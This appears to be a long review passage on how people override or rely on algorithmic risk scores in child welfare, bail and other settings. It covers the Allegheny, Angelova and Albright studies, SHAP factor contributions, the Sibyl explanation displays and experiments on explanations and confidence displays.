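One way around the problem is to study cases where the score was wrong for a known reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues used such cases from Allegheny County, which introduced its tool in August 2016. Because of a software fault, some database queries returned zero for information that was in the records, including families' past contact with child welfare, and workers saw scores based on these false zeros. The researchers later compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct data.

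Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Some of the differences came from changes in the facts of a case rather than from the fault. For example, the county may later identify a different person as the perpetrator.

The study covered 11,802 reports. It left out those without a score, those that the rules required workers to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. The tool labelled some of the remaining reports "mandatory screen-in", a label workers could override only with a supervisor's approval.

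Workers screened in 66 percent of all reports with this label, but only 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. The gap between correctly and wrongly labelled reports is wider still, because the 66 percent includes both. Workers screened in 71 percent of the reports that should have had the label, whether or not it appeared.

The difference was larger for reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15. Workers screened in almost 60 percent of these reports when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30 percent of the rest. The displayed score also made little difference to how often they screened in reports that should have been mandatory, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

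Workers seem to have been better at recognizing underestimated risks than at dismissing overestimated ones. Except among the highest displayed scores, they screened in reports whose scores were too high about as often as correctly scored ones.

Investigators' decisions give some support to the workers' choices. Among screened-in reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. The score could not have influenced them directly, because Allegheny investigators do not see it. But this comparison covers only families that workers chose to investigate, and accepting a family for services is an agency decision that does not prove harm.

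De-Arteaga and her co-authors think the workers did well because they had access to the original records, which were correct, and time to inspect them. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Colleagues who have the scores from the start may never get the same practice at reading the records.

The researchers are unsure whether explanations of the scores would have helped. A list of the facts behind a score might have exposed the false zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The researchers could not test these ideas because they were studying past decisions.

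The workers may not have noticed the errors. The correct score summarises the records, so a worker who ignored the tool and read the records would tend to agree with the correct score more than with the faulty one.

The workers didn't ignore the tool completely. They screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices followed the correct scores more closely afterwards. Among reports that met the criteria for the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent. This rise is hard to reconcile with the finding that the displayed score made little difference to whether workers screened in these same reports. If seeing high scores caused the rise, workers should have screened in fewer of the reports whose displayed scores were too low. There may have been too few badly underestimated reports to show this difference.

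The study also measures errors against the correctly calculated score rather than against what happened to the child. It is good evidence that people with access to the records can protect families from a data fault, but not that they can improve on a model that is working properly.

People also do not always correct faulty advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

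### Racial gaps with and without the workers

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues concluded that relying on the Allegheny tool alone would have produced a larger gap between Black and white children than the workers' decisions did.

In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that their data were unsuitable for this purpose, partly because the variable identifying individual children contained errors. The county then supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated the calculations:

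| | First analysis | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the sample | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Screened in by the tool alone | 71.0% of Black children, 51.0% of white children | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Screened in by workers with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Screened in by workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

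The main result held with the new data, where the racial gap was 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for workers using it. But the apparent rise in screen-ins after the tool's introduction disappeared, and the new data showed workers to be slightly more accurate than the tool rather than less accurate.

Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either the workers or the tool was more accurate. They also doubt that accuracy is a fair test, because workers are then judged on outcomes that the tool was built to predict but they were not trying to. The decision to investigate can also affect those outcomes.

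In the new data, the gap in the workers' own decisions barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points after it. The workers mostly avoided adopting the larger gap that the tool would have produced alone, so it may be misleading to say that they reduced a disparity.

The size of that larger gap depends on the rule the tool is assumed to follow. The researchers had it screen in every child it rated high-risk, which was 58 percent of all children. That is more than the workers screened in, so part of the gap may come from the number of investigations. If the tool had screened in only the children with a mandatory label, the gap would have been 11.7 points.

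A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions. Black children's higher scores may partly reflect their families' greater contact with public agencies. If so, the workers were right to discount them. But if some of the difference reflects real danger, discounting it leaves some children unprotected. Removals from the home are too imperfect a measure of harm to show how much of the difference reflects danger.

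### Bail judges against their algorithm

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from bail decisions, where the law gives judges a single, measurable aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges there must release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and may consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct.

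An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

To deal with the selective labels problem, the researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges roughly at random within each shift and period. The judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, but some released many more than others. When a judge releases nearly everyone, nearly everyone's outcome is observed. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants she released, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. From this they estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants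 would have committed misconduct if released.

They repeated the calculation for defendants at or below each risk score. This told them how much misconduct to expect if the algorithm released the lowest-scoring defendants until it reached a given release rate. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

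Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate avoids mistaking leniency for poor prediction. A judge may override the algorithm just to release more people, which would lead to more misconduct than the algorithm's own cut-off allows. The random assignment was needed to narrow the estimate. Without it, the researchers had to assume the best and then the worst about how every detained defendant would have behaved if released, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

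With the full method, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The version they later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* also reports that 90 percent did worse and 10 percent did better.

An estimated 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent at any release rate, while the rate among the people the judges released was 15.9 percent. But the standard error on the 69 percent is 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all of them. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more certain, with a standard error of 6.1 points.

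The researchers checked whether the judges might have been pursuing some other aim. Counting only violent offences gave similar results. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The better judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the worse judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

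The differences between judges persisted over time, so luck doesn't explain them either. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges probably did better because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. Each judge received a report with some of this information, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and a pretrial officer's concerns.

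The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both of these did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

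The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. In the four shifts after they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. These cases are rare, and usually a different judge had released the person, so a judge can learn almost nothing from them about the next defendant.

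Some of the weaker judges' errors may come from money bail, which they used more often than the better judges did. When a judge sets money bail, the defendant's release depends on whether he can pay, and the report did not cover his finances. A dangerous defendant with money may then go free while a harmless one without it stays in jail. In the study, this counts as poor prediction by the judge, although the bail system is partly the cause.

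### Overrides and blame in Kentucky

A judge may override a recommendation without disagreeing about the risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky before and after the law changed in June 2011. Judges made each decision in a few minutes, during a phone call with a pretrial officer. Before the change, the officer could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The new law required judges to consider this rating and recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and risk was calculated the same way as before.

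Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the rating, though Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases. Albright also estimates that the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

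The judges still demanded money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A judge only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk", to override the recommendation.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would get the blame. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about the study, starts the argument from the fact that only lenient mistakes are visible. The public may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after his release, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After the law changed, a judge who released someone without bail could say that she had followed the legislature's recommendation.

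This explanation fits the results, but the recommendation may also have persuaded some judges that money bail was wrong for these defendants. Either way, a judge who accepts that a defendant is low-risk may still override the recommendation to protect herself. Albright does not test whether the overrides were correct.

The recommendations had a smaller effect on who left jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), always following them would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 percent. One likely reason is that some of the people who no longer needed money bail would have paid it anyway.

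Discretion can also widen a racial gap. Judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to a 2019 paper by Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the recommendations more often.

### Why the findings differ

The results from Allegheny County look much better for human judgement than those from the bail court, but the studies define an error differently. De-Arteaga and her co-authors tested whether workers noticed risks that were in the records but missing from a faulty score. Angelova and her co-authors tested whether judges could predict misconduct better than an algorithm that was working as intended. Workers who did well on the first test could still do badly on the second. Stapleton and her colleagues compared the workers with a correctly calculated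 score on the outcomes the tool was designed to predict, and found no clear advantage for either.

This difference in what counts as an error probably explains most of the contrast. Another possible explanation is that Allegheny workers had better information of their own, such as what a caller had told them. But the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them were less accurate when they used it. Extra information helps only if the person can tell which parts of it predict the outcome.

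Feedback could teach people this, but the Allegheny workers got little of it, and a judge can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done. The bail judges' years of experience did not predict their performance. The feedback they did get sometimes came from a shocking case, which made the weaker judges harsher but no more accurate. A lack of feedback may explain why experts struggle to beat a model, but not why the Allegheny workers looked better than the judges.

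The time available for each decision may also matter. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, whereas De-Arteaga and her co-authors think that having time to inspect records helped the Allegheny workers. But the better and weaker judges worked in the same court under the same procedures, so time is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

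The Allegheny workers also had to convince a supervisor before they could screen out a mandatory report, which may have stopped some poorly reasoned overrides. It may also have stopped some good ones, since workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. None of these studies varied the number of people who made the decision, so the effect of teams is unknown.

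Findings from other fields are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. Another found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how much patients would benefit. But a third found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

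Whether an override counts as an error can also depend on the purpose of the service. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. If the rule is to put the most vulnerable household first, a caseworker breaks it by giving transitional housing to a less vulnerable family. That choice may still do more good if the family is more likely to keep a home.

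The St. Louis records do not show whether this happened. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from past assignments, and they counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers overrode the rule in favour of a type of housing more often when people moving out had recently freed up places there. They also overrode it more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules may explain this.

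Pokharel and colleagues explain the effect of free places with a model in which a caseworker has a limited number of overrides. She should use one only if

gain from overriding now > expected value of saving the override

Suppose an expert has one override left and two decisions to make. If she expects to gain 5 on average from saving it for the last decision, she should use it now only for a gain above 5. She may accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong because she expects to need the override more later. The Allegheny workers who sensed an unspoken limit on overrides had a similar reason to hold back.

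The studies support discretion most clearly when the worker can check the facts behind a score and finds them wrong or incomplete. Discretion can also help when the score measures something other than what the decision is meant to achieve. The case for it is weaker when the worker only weighs the same facts differently from the model, or relies on extra details without knowing whether they predict anything.

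Angelova and her co-authors think that how much discretion a judge should have depends on the judge, since a few did improve on the algorithm. A court would find this hard to apply, because the researchers could estimate how many judges were better than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. How often a judge overrode the algorithm did not help to identify them either. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, only a career in law enforcement predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

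## Whether explanations and confidence displays help

A screener who wants to check the facts behind a score of 19 has to know which facts mattered, and she can't learn that from the score alone. Developers have tried to help with explanations. A global explanation describes how a model works across all cases, for example by ranking its factors by importance. A local explanation covers a single prediction, often by listing factor contributions, the amounts by which each factor raised or lowered the prediction. Developers can also show how confident the model is, so that users know when to look more carefully.

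### How to calculate a factor contribution

Zytek and colleagues calculated contributions with SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory. Suppose several people earn money together and want to divide it fairly. They could imagine joining the work one at a time, and credit each person with the increase in earnings when they join. The increase may depend on who joined earlier, so they average it over every possible order. Economists call each person's share a Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the rule in 1953.

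In SHAP, the factors take the place of the people and the model's output takes the place of the money. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, write the contribution of factor i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S plus i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out i. f(S) is the output when only the factors in S are known, so the second bracket is the change when factor i becomes known as well. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors, there are two orders and each counts for half. The contributions always add up to the gap between this case and the average:

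output for this case = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The calculation is much simpler for a weighted sum, such as the Colorado model, if the factors vary independently. Until a factor's value is known, the best guess is its average. Learning the value replaces the average with the real figure, and the order makes no difference:

contribution = weight × (value − average value)

Suppose that being an infant has a weight of 0.8, and that one reported child in ten is an infant, so the average of this factor is 0.1. Each earlier report about the family has a weight of 0.3, and the average is four reports. For a baby with two earlier reports, the contributions are

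infant: 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.72

earlier reports: 0.3 × (2 − 4) = −0.60

The sum is +0.12. A logistic regression's weighted total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so this does not mean 12 percentage points. Adding 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of removal and subtracting 0.60 cuts them by about 45 percent, so together the two contributions raise the odds by about 13 percent. If a child with average values has a 12 percent probability of removal, this baby's probability is about 13 percent. The screen would show two long bars pointing in opposite directions and an almost average prediction.

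### How contributions can mislead

In the example, each earlier report raises the predicted risk, but the baby's two reports appear as a protective factor because the average reported child has four. Zytek gave Zewe a similar example with three reports and worried that a screener who saw it might stop trusting a model that was working correctly.

The bar depends on what the child is compared with. If the comparison is a child who has never been reported, the same two reports contribute 0.3 × (2 − 0) = +0.60, so the bar points the other way even though the weight, the child and the prediction are unchanged. A label such as "fewer earlier reports than most reported children" would prevent much of the confusion.

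Correlated factors cause a harder problem. Suppose the file also records the number of people who have called about the family, which always equals the number of reports. The model might give the number of reports a weight of 0.3 and the number of callers a weight of zero. The simple formula then gives the number of reports a contribution of −0.60 and the number of callers a contribution of zero.

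Another version of SHAP estimates the unknown values from the known ones. Learning the number of callers first then also reveals the number of reports, so the number of callers is credited with the whole −0.60. If the number of reports is learned first, it gets the credit instead. Each factor averages −0.30 over the two orders, so a factor the model doesn't use appears to matter as much as the one it uses.

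Both versions are correct. One describes the model's formula and the other describes the information in the file, but a screener is unlikely to know which she is looking at. Refitting the model on slightly different records could also change the bars, moving weight from the reports to the callers, without changing any child's prediction.

The Colorado model used each child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no factors for age groups. An explanation could therefore show a large contribution from "less than 1 year old" and none from "age of child", which looks contradictory. Zytek and her co-authors solved this by adding up the contributions and showing a single age factor.

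Contributions also do not show what causes the risk. Erasing one of the baby's old reports from the database would lower her score without making her any safer.

### The five Sibyl displays

Zytek and her co-authors designed five displays for their tool, Sibyl. They expected each one to help with some of the four challenges they had seen among the Larimer County screeners:

| Display | What it shows | Challenges it should reduce |
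|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | Each factor's contribution to this child's score | Lack of trust, disagreement, unclear prediction target, ethical concerns |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some factors had other values | Disagreement, ethical concerns |
| Similar Cases | What happened to past children with similar factor values | Lack of trust, ethical concerns |
| Global Factor Importance | How much the model's accuracy depends on each factor across all cases | Lack of trust, unclear prediction target |
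| Factor Distributions | What past children with a given score had in common, and how many of them the authorities removed | Lack of trust, unclear prediction target |

The details page uses red bars for factors that raise the risk and blue bars for those that lower it. It avoids the words "positive" and "negative" because a positive contribution in machine learning raises the predicted risk, which a screener would consider bad. The team later added a view that lists risk factors and protective factors side by side, as the screeners already did in meetings.

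The researchers dropped Similar Cases before the formal studies. The screeners explained that their profession discourages basing decisions on past cases that look similar, since this can introduce bias or become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The display also weighted every factor equally when finding matches, so two children could count as similar because they shared many unimportant details. County officials thought the display could still be useful for reviewing odd predictions afterwards.

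The thirteen screeners and the twelve data scientists and social scientists then tested the other four displays. After each case, they chose whether to screen it in and marked which displays had helped:

| Display | Helpful to screeners (73 case analyses) | Helpful to the others (75 case analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
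| Global Factor Importance | 0% | 0% |

The screeners clearly preferred the contributions, but the study's design probably widened the gap in two ways. The details page was the default, so everyone saw it. Participants also rated helpfulness case by case, which puts general information at a disadvantage because a screener needs to learn only once that, for example, the authorities removed about half of the children with a score of 20. In interviews, screeners had already suggested using the two global displays for training.

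The Sandbox result is more surprising, because screeners had asked for "what-if" explanations. When they saw a draft of the Sandbox, they worried that colleagues would take it as advice on what to change in a family's life. They thought it would suit supervisors reviewing decisions. Zytek and her co-authors add that it is useful only to someone who already has a particular "what if" in mind, and that it partly repeats the details page.

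The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The factor data were synthetic, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the decisions, and no group worked without Sibyl. The study also did not test whether the displays reduced the four challenges. People who knew little about child welfare rated the contributions almost exactly as helpful as the screeners did, which is a reason for caution. One of them used the score to justify screening out a report without looking closely at the factors.

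Explanations may also introduce biases. Zytek and her co-authors suspect, but did not test, that a list with the protective factors at the top could lead to different decisions from the same list in reverse, because people give too much weight to whatever is most memorable.

### Why a simple model can still confuse people

People often describe weighted sums as easy to understand, and the Colorado model is one. The screeners were nonetheless confused, mostly by the factors.

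Sibyl originally listed more than 400 factors, many with weights at or near zero. One screener asked to see only the ones that mattered, and the next version showed ten unless the user asked for more. Screeners also struggled with entries such as "child has siblings: FALSE", which the researchers changed to "child does not have siblings".

Clearer wording did not always explain a factor's connection with risk. One screener saw a large blue bar because two parents had no date of birth on file, and could not imagine why this would protect a child. The agency may lack birth dates for parents it has rarely dealt with, so a missing date could indicate little past contact. The bar would then accurately show how the model calculated the score, but entering the missing dates would raise the child's score without putting her in any more danger.

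Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that a model can be only as understandable as its factors. They reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable factors and found that only 30 offered any definition. They propose several separate properties instead:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a factor without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words the user knows | "x12" |
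| Human-worded | Uses the phrasing the user would choose | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Refers to something the user can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Has a connection with the prediction that the user can see | Parents' missing dates of birth |
| Trackable | Leads back to the original data | An average heart rate without the readings |

Developers often damage these properties while preparing data for a model. They may split one category into many yes-or-no factors, put numbers on a common scale or fill gaps with estimates. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such steps before showing an explanation, and marking estimated values.

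The best form of a factor also depends on the profession. Screeners had too much data, so the paper suggests adding up separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse reports. But the researchers found that six clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted to see the original pulse signal, since an average hid details they knew how to interpret. Security analysts likewise found the original network logs more useful than the factors that developers had calculated from them.

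These recommendations come from the researchers' experience in five fields, not from a test of whether better factors lead to better decisions. If developers remove every factor that users find strange, the model may become less accurate. If they instead keep such a factor but leave it out of the explanation, users can no longer see when a prediction depends on it.

### Explanations written by language models

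Large language models can turn a list of feature contributions into a short paragraph. In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the three largest SHAP contributions for each of several predictions, such as the price of a house, and asked for a simple narrative. They rated the narratives for correctness themselves, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means no errors. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21 and GPT-4 averaged 1.79. The researchers thought high-stakes decisions would require a consistent 2.

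They also showed narratives and bar charts to 20 people online. Twelve preferred the narratives, four preferred the charts, and the rest had no preference. When asked whether each format helped them know when to trust the algorithm, participants rated their agreement at an average of 3.86 out of 5 for the narratives and 3.09 for the charts. But participants made no decisions, so the study did not test whether they actually knew when to trust it.

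*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system with two parts. One uses the language model GPT-4o to write the narrative, guided by a few samples in the style the user wants. The other grades the narrative, using GPT-4o for accuracy, completeness and style, and a formula for length. An agency could show the bar chart instead of any narrative with a low grade.

Narratives with better style were somewhat less accurate. With no samples, the system graded every narrative as accurate, but the text was long and stiff. One handwritten sample improved the style, but the share graded accurate fell to about 82 percent. Adding three samples that the system had written and checked itself raised the share to 95 percent, according to the paper's main results. The paper's breakdown by dataset implies only about 80 percent for the best settings, largely because of two datasets where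 the grader may have been wrong. It seems to have rejected phrases such as "larger file size" because it had no information about the usual size.

Child welfare would run into the same problem. The phrase "fewer earlier reports than average" would make the baby's blue bar clear, but neither part of the system can check it without knowing the average. When judging accuracy, the grader agreed with human labels on 96 percent of 50 test narratives, but no domain experts judged whether the narratives were useful to them.

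Lukassen and colleagues did test whether narratives are useful, though with language models in place of human readers. The models had to judge how far wrong a forecast of a household's electricity use would be. They were right in 41.7 percent of cases when given the SHAP contributions and the forecasting model's past accuracy, and in 39.2 percent when also given a well-written narrative. This difference could easily be due to chance. Narratives did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and on one with abnormal data they seemed to make the language models worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. These results are a reason to be cautious about fluent text, though people may react differently.

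### Feeling informed, relying more and deciding better

People can find an explanation helpful, or follow the model more because of it, without making better decisions. Many early experiments reported that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants. Anything that persuaded people to copy the model would have improved their results, and copying it every time would have improved them further.

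Bansal and colleagues cite the house-price research of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reporting that people's average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, but that the model's own error was only $200,000. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors varied how much participants could see of models that made identical predictions. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few factors were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

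Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that copying the AI would not help. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

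On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone was right 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence reached 89 percent. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88 percent, so the explanations did not help. Explanations also gave no significant benefit on the other two tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

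On beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw explanations selected by a human expert found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the two groups were about equally accurate.

Fluent explanations from language models have produced similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied predictions, which were right about 70 percent of the time, and explained them in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

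The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed participants down. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources, by contrast, increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

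There is at least one clear exception. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time:

| What people saw | Followed the model when it was right | Answered correctly when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
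| Prediction with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and only participants who saw them did better than the model alone. Judging by its test statistics, the experiment probably had fewer than 100 participants in total, but the differences were large. The task may explain these differences, because a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a reader can find the faulty step in a bad one. *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that explanations help when they let people check whether the answer is right.

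This can't be the whole explanation, since Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from written arguments on the same kind of question. The arguments were at most two sentences long, and an expert had written a plausible one for every wrong answer. Such short arguments may give readers too little to check. On book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's errors without help, highlighted words improved accuracy when the AI was wrong.

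Explanations can mislead professionals too. In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for patients in written cases. A model's recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with expert psychopharmacologists. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief and easily understood explanation, clinicians did worse than when they worked alone. CORA's sources misled some of the dermatology physicians in a similar way.

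A contribution lets a screener check the facts behind a score, such as whether the mother really has a criminal record or the family has no earlier reports, but not whether 0.3 is the right weight for a report or removal is the right outcome to predict. Contributions are therefore most likely to help when the data are wrong, as in Allegheny County's software fault. They would help much less when the facts are true but the prediction is still wrong. None of these experiments tested contributions for either purpose in child welfare.

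### Displays of confidence

A model's confidence in a yes-or-no answer is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Many models are poorly calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence scores before showing them to anyone.

A risk score needs a different display, one that shows how reliable the estimate is. A tool might show a range of 8 to 22 percent next to a probability of 14 percent, or warn that it has little history for the family. The experiments here mostly concern confidence in a single answer, so they are only a rough guide to how screeners would use such a range.

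In Bansal's study, everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the participants' good results might have come from the answer alone. The 2026 LSAT experiment tested predictions with and without probabilities. People who saw probabilities followed the model less often when it was right but did better when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was about the same as with the prediction alone.

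According to Marusich and colleagues, an earlier 2024 study by some of the same researchers found that people made better decisions when they had information about a model's uncertainty than when they had only its prediction.

Bansal and colleagues also tried using the AI's confidence to decide what to explain. When confidence was high, people saw an explanation only for the AI's answer. When it was lower, they also saw the case for the second most likely answer. This made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. A person who rightly doubts an answer still has to find a better one, and the cases that are difficult for the model may be difficult for people too.

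Even an accurate probability helps only if people combine it correctly with what they know. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists in their study often failed to do this.

A warning that the tool has almost no history for a family may be more useful to a screening team than a confidence percentage, because the team can respond by giving the score less weight and spending its few minutes on the allegation. Neither the Colorado trial nor the Sibyl study tested this. The Colorado trial also cannot show whether explanations would have changed decisions, since its workers received none.

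## Training, timing and rules for using a score

An agency can also change how staff use a score without changing how it is displayed. It can train them, control when they see the score, tell them how past cases turned out, or limit when they may depart from the score.

### Training

A trainer can clear up some confusion about scores in a few minutes, for example by explaining which probability each score stands for or that the Colorado model ignores the new allegation. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that researchers had begun to design training materials with Allegheny's workers. To teach workers what a score leaves out, the county would have to be less secretive about the model's inputs.

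Recognising when a score is wrong is harder to teach. Seeing examples of the AI's output did not stop the radiologists in Agarwal's study from double counting, and AI training did not stop the doctors in Qazi's trial from following faulty advice.

Practicing on cases where a model fails might work better than being warned about its failures. For example, trainees could guess the scores of two families with identical records but very different allegations, and then learn that the Colorado model scores them the same. The Colorado trial can't show whether its training helped, because it varied whether teams saw the score, not whether they were trained.

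If the model fails in half of the practice cases but only a tenth of real cases, trainees may learn to overrule it far too often. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a training programme that reduced cognitive biases and led people to take more advice. But that programme comes from research on human advisers, and taking more advice is an improvement only if the advice is good.

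### Deciding before seeing the score

Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation as older examples. Users could record their own judgement before seeing a risk score. This is meant to stop them from simply adopting the score, and it gives them something to compare with it.

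*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test with AI advice. The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

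| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

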